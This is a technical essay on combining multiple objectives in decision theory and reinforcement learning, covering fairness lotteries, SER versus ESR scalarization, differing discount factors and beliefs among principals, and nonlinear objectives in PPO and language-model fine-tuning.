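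| Option | Heads | Tails | Chances before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the first person | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Give it to the second person | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Toss the coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

From the two middle columns alone, it is hard to see what the toss could add. However the coin lands, one person has the good and the other doesn't, just as if nobody had tossed it. According to a principle called State Dominance, two options are equally good overall if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world, so the toss adds nothing. Diamond's case is a counterexample to that principle if the last column matters in its own right. He is therefore challenging Harsanyi's second assumption, that the group's preferences should have the structure of expected utility.

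A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the toss also prevents a quarrel and protects the mother from suspicion of favouritism. These side effects are part of the outcome, so expected utility can already account for them. To separate them from fairness itself, suppose the children will never find out how their mother decided. Anyone who still thinks she should toss the coin is relying on the children's chances alone, and no weighted sum of those chances can reproduce that preference.

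### What each rule gives up

By Harsanyi's theorem, an agent that satisfies independence and ranks policies by their average returns must use a weighted sum. SER with a function such as Nash welfare also ranks policies by average returns, so it violates independence. ESR satisfies independence because it is an expected utility over return vectors, but it violates the Pareto principle for average returns unless u is a weighted sum.

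Fan and colleagues illustrate the effect of ESR with two policies. One leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always gives both users slightly less than 0.5, such as (0.49, 0.49). The gamble has the higher average for both users. The table uses the geometric mean for Nash welfare and equal weights for the weighted sum.

| | Weighted sum | SER, Nash welfare | ESR, Nash welfare |
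|---|---|---|---|
| Fair toss or treat outright | Indifferent (0.5 each) | Toss (0.5 against 0) | Indifferent (0 each) |
| Even gamble or a sure (0.49, 0.49) | Gamble (0.5 against 0.49) | Gamble (0.5 against 0.49) | Sure outcome (0.49 against 0) |
| Satisfies independence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can choose a lower average return for every user | No | No | Yes |
| Favours balance as such | No | Yes, between averages | Yes, within each run |

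Fan and colleagues think ESR's choice is right, because the gamble is unfair in every run and looks fair only on average. This is reasonable when the sure outcome is (0.49, 0.49). But the geometric mean of every run of the gamble is 0, so an ESR agent would also choose a sure (0.01, 0.01) over it. If each user wants a high expected return, both would prefer the gamble, and the agent would overrule them for the sake of fairness between them.

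Users who dislike risk may sometimes agree with the agent. If each values x at √x, the gamble is worth 0.5 to each and a sure 0.49 is worth 0.7, so both prefer the sure outcome. But a sure 0.01 is worth only 0.1 to each, so both would prefer the gamble, while an agent using the geometric mean would still choose the sure outcome. How much ESR gives up therefore depends on whether its function reflects the users' attitudes to risk or a view about equality added by the designer.

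A weighted sum avoids both problems but doesn't reward balance. It allows a fair toss when the children are tied, but if one child has even a tiny advantage, such as a slightly bigger appetite, that child gets every treat.

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) compare SER and ESR in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, calling SER the welfare of expected utilities and ESR the expected value of welfare. They note that someone who follows ESR never wants to change an earlier decision, because the best choice doesn't depend on branches that can no longer occur. If only consequences count, someone who strictly prefers to divide the chances cannot also be consistent over time. The three replies below are attempts to keep the mother's preference without the endless tossing.

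### Keeping to a plan made in advance

Machina replies that risks people have borne are still relevant after they have passed. The child who lost had a fair chance of winning, and a mother who takes this into account gives the treat to the winner. She is resolute, and she gives up the Consequentialism condition.

Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, apply the idea to someone who loses the draw. A random device proposes how to divide a pie between a responder and a passive player. Suppose it gives the whole pie to one or the other with equal probability. The responder can accept the proposal, or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who is offered nothing may reject the division as unfair if she judges it alone, but she can accept it if she also counts her earlier chance of getting the whole pie.

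An artificial agent that behaves this way isn't hard to build. A mixture policy makes its draw once, at the start of a run, and keeps the result. A designer could also use the coin toss to set the weights. If the first child wins, the agent puts all the weight on that child's return, so handing over the treat scores 1 and another toss scores 0.5. But the problem returns if the agent replans during the run and scores the remaining options by SER.

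An agent that can keep to a plan still needs a reason to do so, and Bradley and Stefánsson offer one. They propose that chances have diminishing value, so that a half chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat. Planning to toss again whenever the first child wins would lower that child's overall chance from 1/2 to 1/4 and raise the second child's to 3/4. If the value of a chance is its square root, a single toss is worth √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41 and the plan with the extra toss is worth √0.25 + √0.75 = 1.37, so the mother has a reason to stop after one toss.

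Bradley and Stefánsson assume in their calculation that the mother would have accepted the result if the second child had won. A mother who evaluates afresh would toss again in that case too, so each child would keep an overall chance of 1/2. Her second toss would be fair but useless, and harmful if the ice cream is melting. Judged from the start, a single toss is at least as good as any longer sequence, so the plan still gives her no reason to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a compatible explanation from Nissan-Rozen that doesn't depend on the odds. On this explanation, the treat belongs to the winner once the coin has landed, and the other child no longer has a claim to it.

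Bradley and Stefánsson defend keeping to the plan only in some cases. In the Allais paradox, some people give up a chance of a larger prize to remove a small risk of winning nothing, but accept the same extra risk when they would probably win nothing anyway. These preferences also violate independence. Bradley and Stefánsson think such a person should decide afresh once part of the uncertainty has gone, because the remaining risk can still be removed whatever happened earlier. They think a fair toss is different because it has already benefited both children, and that benefit lasts only if the mother respects the result. Their case for keeping to the plan therefore depends on the claim that a losing child has gained something from having had a chance.

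### What people do after the draw

Andreoni and colleagues tested how people handle the conflict. In their basic problem, 20 lottery tickets give two equally deserving households a chance at a prize. Household A already holds the 10 red tickets, which it did nothing to earn, and the participant divides the 10 blue ones between the two. Most people give all the blue tickets to household B, so that each has a 50% chance.

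The participant then learns that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again. Most people now split them equally. But household A would also have won if the winning ticket had been red, so its overall chance of winning is 50% + 25% = 75%. This pattern was the most common in the experiment, and it did not fade as people gained experience.

One explanation is that these people are inconsistent in the same way as a myopic agent. If so, those who know they will change their minds should want to commit to their first decision. Roughly 40% of participants preferred commitment, and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. But the people most likely to change their allocation tended to want flexibility. Commitment was most popular among those least likely to change it, many of whom may just have wanted to avoid answering twice.

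Andreoni and colleagues also asked people to write a complete plan before the draw. Many gave household B all the blue tickets and, in the same plan, asked for an equal split if the winning ticket was blue. Participants could see both steps at once, so a change of mind doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule, roughly that when luck has left people with unequal claims, it is right to make those claims equal.

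Under that rule, the mother should toss again. The first child's claim to the treat is a result of luck, and another toss would restore equality. The same would be true after every later toss. The rule didn't lead to this repetition in the experiment, because participants could reallocate the tickets only once before the prize went to the winning ticket. So the evidence supports the mother's wish to equalize chances, but it doesn't show that people accept a completed fair draw as final. Trautmann and Wakker had predicted that people would be inconsistent in this way, judging the process before a draw and the outcome after it. They suggest that organizations can help by committing their members to a fair process in advance, for example when a team has to allocate one attractive task.

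### Counting the fair chance as part of the outcome

Another reply, whose best-known defender is the philosopher John Broome, keeps independence but redescribes the mother's options. On this view, "the first child gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the first child gets the treat outright" are different outcomes, because only the second is unfair to the other child. Suppose the fair version is worth 1 + f and the unfair version is worth 1. The mother then prefers the toss for the ordinary reason that it scores 1 + f however the coin lands, which is better than giving either child the treat outright.

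This also removes the mother's reason to toss again. Once the coin has landed, giving the treat to the winner is already worth 1 + f, and another toss cannot make the result fairer. Consequentialism also holds, at least formally, since the mother compares only the outcomes still open to her. Bradley and Stefánsson regard this as one of two acceptable ways to model the case. The other is to describe outcomes only by who gets the good and accept that the past matters.

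The value f has to depend on the children's overall chances, not on the act of tossing. If every toss earned f, the mother would keep tossing to collect it. The entropy bonus in CAPQL has roughly this effect, so it would represent fairness poorly.

The fair chance also exists only while the result is unknown. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the mother should avoid learning how the coin landed until she has decided which side belongs to which child. Learning it earlier would destroy the fair chance she is trying to provide, whereas free information ordinarily cannot hurt someone who maximizes expected utility.

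If fair treatment is good for the children themselves, it belongs in their utilities, and Diamond's case no longer counts against Harsanyi. A weighted sum of these utilities favours the toss, but the agent's objectives are no longer just the number of treats each child gets. To use this approach in reinforcement learning, a designer would need a reward that depends on the odds the agent used, which can't be determined from the final state.

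One main difficulty is that any violation of independence disappears if outcomes are described in enough detail, so the axiom risks ruling nothing out. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only when the difference gives someone a good reason to prefer one to the other. This is sensible, but the dispute is then about which reasons are good, which the axiom cannot settle.

Second, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent can rank every gamble over its outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. But no policy can guarantee the outcome "the first child gets the treat after a fair toss", because a fair toss sometimes favours the second child. The theorem therefore requires the mother to rank options that could not exist. Her actual choices are still consistent, but the theorem gives little reason to describe them as maximizing expected utility.

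### Rejecting independence: geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant accepts that wanting a fair toss violates independence, and concludes that the axiom is wrong. He develops the idea in a series of posts on geometric rationality, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds from small pieces. In one version, an agent has a probability distribution over several utility functions. To score a gamble, it finds the expected value of each utility function and then takes the geometric average of the results. For two equally likely functions, this is:

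√(E[U₁] × E[U₂])

This is SER with Nash welfare. If the agent gives all the probability to one utility function, geometric rationality reduces to ordinary expected utility, so it is the weaker requirement.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than Boston, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. This table gives one possible set of numbers for these preferences.

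| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were impossible, they would choose Boston. Since the job offer might come, they need a plan for what to do if it doesn't. "California, otherwise Atlanta" gives expected utilities of (2.2, 8.2) and a product of 18.0. "California, otherwise Boston" gives (2, 8.4) and 16.8. The first plan is better because Bob already does so well if they go to California that they should choose the city Alice prefers if they don't. Adding the same chance of California to both cities reverses the couple's preference between them, as the extra coin did for the mother.

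Suppose the offer doesn't come, and someone proposes to move the couple's booking from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee. If the couple reconsidered from scratch, they would pay, because Boston's product is higher. They would have paid for something they could have planned for free. Critics of non-standard preferences often cite this kind of exploitation as evidence of irrationality. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse to pay because they still care about the branch in which Bob would have gone to California.

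The same attitude explains why the mother doesn't toss the coin again. She gives the treat to the winner because the other child had a half chance of getting it, and that chance still counts. Rejecting independence would not be enough to stop her, because a mother who rejected it but considered only the remaining possibilities would toss forever. Geometric rationality therefore depends on the resolute reply, and has to explain why possibilities that are gone should still matter.

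Bob could fairly complain about this. He lost the job in California, and he must also live in the city he likes less because of a benefit he never received. The child who lost the toss could complain too, but that child at least lost to someone with an equal claim. Bob is worse off after his bad luck than he would have been if good luck had never been possible.

The answer also depends on when the couple makes their plan. With the numbers in the table, Atlanta is the better second choice only if the chance of a job offer is more than 1/9. A couple who planned earlier, when an offer seemed only 10% likely, would have chosen Boston, even though after the bad news they would have the same options and preferences as the couple who planned at 80%. Garrabrant lets couples who never made a plan follow the one they would have made with enough thought, but there may be many earlier moments when they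 could have made it. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum doesn't need to decide which moment to plan from, because it would choose the same city in every case.

### When there is a second treat

If the mother had another treat next week and counted the total over both weeks, she could have the children take turns instead of tossing a coin. Under SER, turns and separate tosses are equally good because both average (1, 1), as with the alternating policy in White's problem. Under ESR with the product, turns are better. They score 1, while separate tosses score 0.5 because one child gets both treats half the time.

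A mother might reasonably want to toss a coin when there is one treat for her two children, but have them take turns when there are two treats. Neither criterion can express both preferences, but the two-layer formula that Kim and colleagues proposed in *AETDICE* can. It takes the square root of each child's total in each run, averages these values across runs for each child, and multiplies the two averages. With one treat, a coin toss scores 0.25 and giving the treat outright to one child scores 0. With two treats, taking turns scores 1 and tossing separately for each treat scores 0.73.

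This combination gives up more than SER or ESR alone. It violates independence, so when there is only one treat, the mother must still stick to the result of the toss. It also scores a certain (0.49, 0.49) at 0.49 and the even gamble at 0.25, so it accepts a lower average return for both children. This is a loss if the children care only about their expected number of treats, but not if each would prefer half a treat for certain to an even chance of a whole one.

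## Objectives with different beliefs or time horizons: when weighted sums shift over time

Harsanyi's theorem leaves few alternatives to a weighted sum. Weighted sums have been the easy case so far because they reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP, whose optimal policy needs no memory. This reduction works only if the objectives share a discount factor and a model of the world. If either differs, a weighted sum fixed at the start of a run implies different relative weights later.

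Discount factors can differ because some users are more patient than others. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz also give the example of production, where different costs fall at unrelated rates as technology improves.

### Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5

Suppose two objectives have equal weights at the start. A reward t steps away counts for 0.9ᵗ on the patient objective and 0.5ᵗ on the impatient one, so the patient objective's relative weight is:

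(0.9/0.5)ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ

It grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step and reaches about 19 after five.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the effect with an example of procrastination. At each step, an agent either works, earning 0.3 on the patient objective, or plays, earning 0.5 on the impatient one. The table shows the value of each choice when the agent plans at step 0.

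| Step | Relative weight of the patient objective | Value of working | Value of playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.270 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.243 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 0.177 | 0.016 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, for a total of 3.20. Always working scores 3.00 and always playing scores 1.00.

No stationary policy can follow this plan, because the agent is always in the same state. Randomizing doesn't help, since playing with probability p at every step scores 3 − 2p. The earlier result that a stationary random policy can match any policy's average returns relied on a single set of visitation frequencies. With two discount factors, the policy would have to match two sets.

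Now suppose the agent replans at step 1 and resets the weights to equal. It faces the same choice as at step 0, so it plays again and plans to start work at step 2. This repeats at every later step, so the agent plays forever and earns less than a third of what its first plan would have.

This doesn't depend on the example's numbers. Suppose two plans begin with the same action and differ only afterwards, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between their values on the two objectives, measured just after that action. Before the action, the agent compares the plans by the sign of w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂. After the action, it uses the same weights but compares them by the sign of w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. The two signs agree for all possible differences only if γ₁ = γ₂. In the example, playing instead of working at step 1 changes the total by 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 as seen from step 0, but by 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 as seen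 from step 1.

Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem by adding two assumptions to Harsanyi's. Preferences between plans must stay consistent over time, both for each objective and for the agent as a whole, and every objective must affect the agent's overall preferences. Harsanyi's theorem then requires the same weights in every state, and with fixed weights, consistency over time requires equal discount factors. No rule for combining objectives can therefore meet all the conditions if the discount factors are free to differ.

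### Adding the weights to the state

Pitis addresses this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by γᵢ/γ, where γᵢ is the objective's discount factor and γ is the agent's overall discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.556 after one step. Playing is then worth 0.278 and working 0.3, so the agent starts work as planned.

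Changing γ rescales all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change what the agent does after any given history. It would matter for comparing situations with different histories, and Pitis leaves the choice of γ open as a normative question.

If the state includes the current weights, the combined reward is Markovian again. This works the same way as adding accumulated reward to the state under ESR, but takes much less computation because it adds one number per objective. If the discount factors are constant, a count of the steps taken is enough.

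Feinberg and Shwartz had worked out much of this in the 1990s. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that with several discount factors there may be no stationary policy close to optimal, although an optimal policy exists if it can also depend on time. Pitis added the argument from axioms, which explains why a better choice of fixed weights would not help.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem arises even when everyone receives identical rewards. Two people own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expanded it, each would pay $1 million and earn nothing for one year, then earn $6 million a year after that. Their discount factors are 2/3 and 1/3. The table gives discounted totals in millions of dollars.

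| When they expand | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The patient owner would expand at once and the impatient one never would, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. A manager who couldn't track how many years had passed would do best by expanding with probability of about 0.19 each year, which gives a sum of 13.7.

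In the long run, the best policy maximizes the most patient principal's objective and breaks ties in favor of the next most patient. Bahmani and colleagues' algorithm therefore finds this long-run policy first, then works backwards through the early steps, where the other principals' objectives can still outweigh the most patient principal's. The algorithm is efficient unless two discount factors are nearly equal. In one example with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the early phase lasts 762 steps. Stationary policies, which cannot depend on the time step, give a worse result, and deciding whether any of them reaches a given total is NP-hard.

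### Should the first day decide everything?

Economists had already argued about whether a group should let its weights shift. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if people discount the future differently, every efficient way of combining their preferences is dynamically inconsistent unless it follows one person's preferences alone. In an earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, they had concluded that the same must be true of a single decision maker with several "personalities".

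Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this result assumes the group ranks future plans the same way at every date. Without that assumption, the group can keep to its plans by giving each member a weight proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ at time t, the rule that Pitis later derived for artificial agents. A group whose members have different discount factors cannot keep to its plans if its weights stay fixed.

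Millner and Heal's main example concerns 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune that a planner divides equally. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share over the next ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then returns and applies equal weights again, she will take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already benefited from her share. If Bertha expected this transfer, she would also have little reason to save.

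They find resetting more plausible when different people decide at each date, at least as a description of what happens. For example, each generation of a country with a large oil deposit will probably decide how much to extract by weighing the opinions of people alive at the time. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) mentions a related preference, in societies that forget the distant past, that how a resource was allocated ten years ago should not affect decisions now.

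Pitis shares the concern that shifting weights let preferences at the first step determine all later choices. After five steps, the play objective has only about 5% of the total weight, although playing would be as enjoyable then as at the start. One compromise is to reset the weights occasionally. An agent that resets them every 30 steps plays once in each period and scores 3.19, almost as much as the original plan. Resetting every two steps lowers the score to 2.09, below the 3.00 from always working.

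The other compromise, historical discounting, mixes a little of the current preferences into the weights at every step. Pitis tests it on an agent that gradually comes to value an occasional break instead of constant play. When the old weights count for 90% of each update, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then takes a break every ten steps. Judged by its initial preferences, this scores 3.105 out of a possible 3.200. An agent that ignores the old weights plays for the first five steps and scores 2.635. The compromise seems attractive here, but the example is small and someone still has to choose the percentage.

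### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Differences in belief also shift the weights, but the shift depends on what the agent observes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as companies or countries, that jointly build a machine to act for both. They have different goals and make different predictions about what the machine will encounter. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, where each party judges policies by its own beliefs.

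Because the machine may choose at random among policies, a Pareto-optimal policy again maximizes a weighted sum for some weights:

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

E₁ is an average under the first party's beliefs and E₂ under the second's. Each average can be split according to what the machine might observe:

Eᵢ[Uᵢ] = Σₒ Pᵢ(o) Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o]

Once the machine has observed o, its actions can affect only the terms for that observation. It should therefore maximize:

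w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

The policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the machine's observations, given the machine's past actions. If the parties share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and the machine observes something to which Alice gave a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities would make the ratio 9 to 1. If the machine had first observed the opposite, the probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.7, and the ratio would have been 1 to 7.

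Before the observation, Alice expects her share of the weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.69. Bob expects his share to average 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, also 0.69. Both can accept the arrangement because each expects to gain influence.

The weight shifts from differing beliefs and differing discount factors multiply. If Alice's discount factor were 0.5 and Bob's 0.9, a step with this observation would multiply Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 3 × 0.5/0.9, or about 1.7.

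Critch's main example is a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

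No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it always gives one person all of it. At the boundaries it can choose between two of these options, but someone still expects less than 27. With shifting weights, the robot starts at equal weights. After seeing red, it scores giving Alice everything at 27, splitting at 20 and giving Bob everything at 3. This requires a large enough disagreement, because if each were only 60% confident, giving Alice everything would score 18 and the robot would split the cake.

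Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind for FrozenLake, a grid world with slippery ice. One principal believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that a fifth of moves would fail and wanted goal 2. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second principal's relative weight by 0.8. After eight successful moves, that weight had fallen to 17% of its initial level, and the agent turned towards goal 1.

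In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and under this rule it can never recover. The experiment mainly confirms that the agent follows the theorem, but it also shows how much a principal can lose by being overconfident.

### A fair bet or a defect?

Critch argues that the parties are in effect betting on the colour, so the one who predicts it correctly gets more weight, and that this shift follows from Pareto optimality rather than from any view about who deserves more. If the robot resets its weights to equal after seeing the cake, it splits the cake, and each party's expected value at the start falls from 27 to 20, so both would have wanted to rule out the reset in advance.

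The agent is coherent. Critch shows that it acts like a single expected utility maximizer that believes either Alice's beliefs and goals are both correct or Bob's are, but is unsure which. Its weights change through ordinary Bayesian updates on that question. Critch adds that such an update might feel to the agent like discovering the answer to a moral question.

A stronger objection is that Alice and Bob cannot both be right. If the two colours are equally likely, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, worse than the 20 from an even split. Pitis argues that the bargain is suboptimal when the agent has better information than its principals, and suggests trying to unify their beliefs first. This is persuasive if the robot already knows something about the colour. However, Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In that case, it is less clear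 that the robot should overrule a bet they both want.

The parties may also misreport their beliefs, a problem Critch leaves open. Suppose Bob, like Alice, is really 90% sure of red. If he says so, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If he claims to be only 70% sure, the robot still splits a red cake but gives him all of a green one, which raises his expected value from 20 to 21. Alice's expected value, by her own estimate, falls from 20 to 18.

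Even an honest bet works only if the loser accepts the outcome. In FrozenLake, Desai and colleagues estimated at each step what the second principal would expect to receive, and this estimate dropped sharply when the agent turned towards goal 1. They note that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) likewise write that the benefits of such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them once the bets are settled. Their model assumes that the principals cannot control the machine after building it, and they leave to future work the case in which a loser could still demand a reset.

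## Nonlinear objectives in training robots and language models

Most of the problems so far were small enough to solve by hand, so when an agent missed a good outcome, the scalarization function was usually the cause. With large neural networks, another possible cause is that training never finds the policy that the function ranks first. Recent studies of robots and language models don't always separate the two causes.

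### Where PPO applies the weights

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm for training both robots and language models. It relies on the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely, but it limits the size of each update. If A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of:

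min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, once the probability of an action with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the objective, so the update stops increasing it.

With several objectives, the usual method combines the advantages into a weighted sum and then clips once. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) proposes D3PO, which clips each objective separately and then applies the weights. Suppose an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9, the weights are equal, and the action's probability has already risen by more than 20%. The combined advantage is +0.05, so the usual method stops raising the probability. D3PO ignores the +1 but still counts the −0.9, so it brings the probability back down.

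Ambadkar and colleagues regard this as a learning signal that the usual method discards. But the action is slightly good under the user's weights, so stopping is not a mistake. Within the 20% range, both methods compute the same update from the same advantages. D3PO still optimizes a weighted sum, and it seems better described as a stricter limit on step size when objectives disagree.

The firmer limit helped. The table gives average hypervolume, in units of 100,000, over five training runs on three simulated robots. The method in the middle column rescales each objective's advantages separately but still clips only once.

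| Robot | Weight, then clip | Rescale each objective, clip once | Clip each objective, then weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |

All three versions use weighted sums, so the gains are not evidence against linear scalarization. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the separate clipping, but on the humanoid about half of the gain came from rescaling. Rescaling also slightly changes the overall objective, because dividing one objective's advantages by their spread has the same effect as dividing its weight by that spread. In a longer test on the humanoid, D3PO reached 4.03, compared with 1.69 for CAPQL, the weighted-sum method with an entropy bonus.

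### Four nonlinear versions of PPO

Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that D3PO would find only the extremes in Deep Sea Treasure. They therefore tried four ways of building a nonlinear function into PPO, and report that all four made training unstable or worse. They give no scores, so readers can't tell how much worse training became.

One version replaces the weighted sum of the clipped terms Lᵢ with a smooth maximum:

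(1/τ) log Σ exp(τwᵢLᵢ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the largest term dominates. When τ was large, nearly all of the update went to one objective, and the update exceeded the step-size limit that clipping is meant to enforce. When τ was small, the formula was almost linear. No stable setting was found in between.

A more basic problem is that the formula, as written, favours the largest term, although Ambadkar and colleagues describe it as emphasizing the objective that is doing worst. With equal weights, τ = 10 and clipped terms of 0.2 and −0.1, the better objective gets 82% of the emphasis. The formula is a smooth maximum, which is convex, and the best outcome under an increasing convex function is always optimal for some weighted sum too. Even a perfect optimizer therefore could not use the formula to reach the concave part of a front.

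The terms Lᵢ also don't measure how well the policy does on each objective. Advantages average zero by definition, so every term is about zero at the start of each update, whether the objective's return is high or low. The function is neither SER nor ESR because it isn't applied to returns.

The anchor-based version adds a bonus to each objective's advantage, proportional to the gap between a target return and the expected return from the current state. The gap, and therefore the bonus, is the same for every action in that state. If two actions have advantages of +1 and −1 and the bonus is 3, they become +4 and +2, so training makes whichever action the agent tries more likely. Without clipping, the bonus's effects cancel on average because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so it contributes only noise. Clipping makes the cancellation incomplete. Measuring the gap from the returns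 of actual runs made it depend on the action, but those returns varied too much.

For Nash welfare, Ambadkar and colleagues weighted each objective by 1 divided by its expected future return, measured from a worst-case value. When an estimate of this return is near zero, a small error produces a huge weight, a problem similar to the biased gradients described in the earlier section on Space Traders. Limiting the weights helped, but the limited weights no longer corresponded to Nash welfare.

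Here too, the problem arises before the clipping. Suppose a run has already earned (9, 0) and is expected to earn another (1, 5). Weights based only on future reward are in the ratio 1 to 1/5, so the first objective gets 83% of the weight. Weights based on the expected totals, (10, 5), would give it only 33%. Under ESR, the weights must also account for accumulated reward, and under SER they must use averages over whole runs. Ambadkar and colleagues also tried a global value estimate, which made the weights stable, but they objected that the weights no longer adapted. SER doesn't need weights that change from state to state, so they may have rejected the version closest to a standard criterion.

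The last version used a nonlinear function inside the clipping range and a weighted sum outside it. Objectives kept crossing the edge of that range from one batch of data to the next, which made their weights jump.

Ambadkar and colleagues blame clipping in all four cases, arguing that a step limit chosen for fixed weights is wrong when the weights depend on the data. That is plausible for the smooth maximum with a large τ and for the hybrid. But three of the four versions would have optimized the wrong objective even without clipping, so the experiments are weak evidence that PPO cannot handle nonlinear objectives. A designer can also keep the clipping unchanged by computing a nonlinear score first and giving it to PPO as an ordinary reward.

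### A front with a gap in it

*GraphAllocBench* takes this approach. Its agent plays a city planner who divides limited resources among competing demands, adding or removing one unit of production per step. At each step, a smoothed Chebyshev function turns the objectives' current values into one reward. The agent is therefore trained on the return of scalarized rewards from the first section, not SER or ESR. Evaluation runs the policy deterministically and scores only the final allocation, for which SER and ESR would agree. Because the policy can't randomize during evaluation, the front's concave parts matter.

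The benchmark's developers describe the smoothed Chebyshev function as more robust than weighted sums on such fronts, but they publish no scores that compare the two with everything else held equal. They compare their agent with three other algorithms on 16 problems, scoring each by the share of the ideal hypervolume it reached. Their agent scored 1.00 on the simplest problem, which has a smooth convex front, and 0.28 and 0.30 on the two with non-convex, discontinuous fronts. Those two scores were still the highest of the four algorithms, though scores on the first of the two problems varied widely between runs.

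The formulas for that problem show why it is so hard. If the planner makes none of the first product, the two objectives depend on how many units of the second it makes:

| Units of the second product | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The outcome at six units lies far below the chord between its neighbours on the front, at zero and seven, so no weighted sum selects it. The Chebyshev function can correct this failure of the objective. But the agent must still give up almost everything on the first objective before it gains anything on the second, so an agent that learns one unit at a time has little reason to continue. Many of the learned policies stopped where the second objective was zero. Such outcomes add nothing to the hypervolume, which partly explains the low score.

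Changing the network can matter as much as changing the scalarization function. On a problem with 100 demands and 100 resources, replacing a standard network with one that follows the links between them raised the hypervolume from 3.6 million to 14.2 million, with the scalarization function unchanged. However, the new network matched the user's stated preferences less closely, with an ordering score of 0.67, down from 0.86.

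### Where the function goes in a language model

Developers fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning on rewards such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and brevity. In the usual setup, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so each run is one response. ESR applies a nonlinear function to each response's rewards and then averages the results, while SER averages each reward over many prompts before applying the function.

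Suppose half of a model's responses are correct but long, and the other half are brief but wrong. If each response scores 1 or 0 for correctness and for brevity, both scores average 0.5. With the minimum as the scalarization function, SER takes the minimum of these averages and gives 0.5, while ESR averages the minimum for each response and gives 0, because no response is both correct and brief. ESR seems the natural choice for these two objectives, since a reader who gets a wrong answer doesn't benefit from a correct answer given to someone else.

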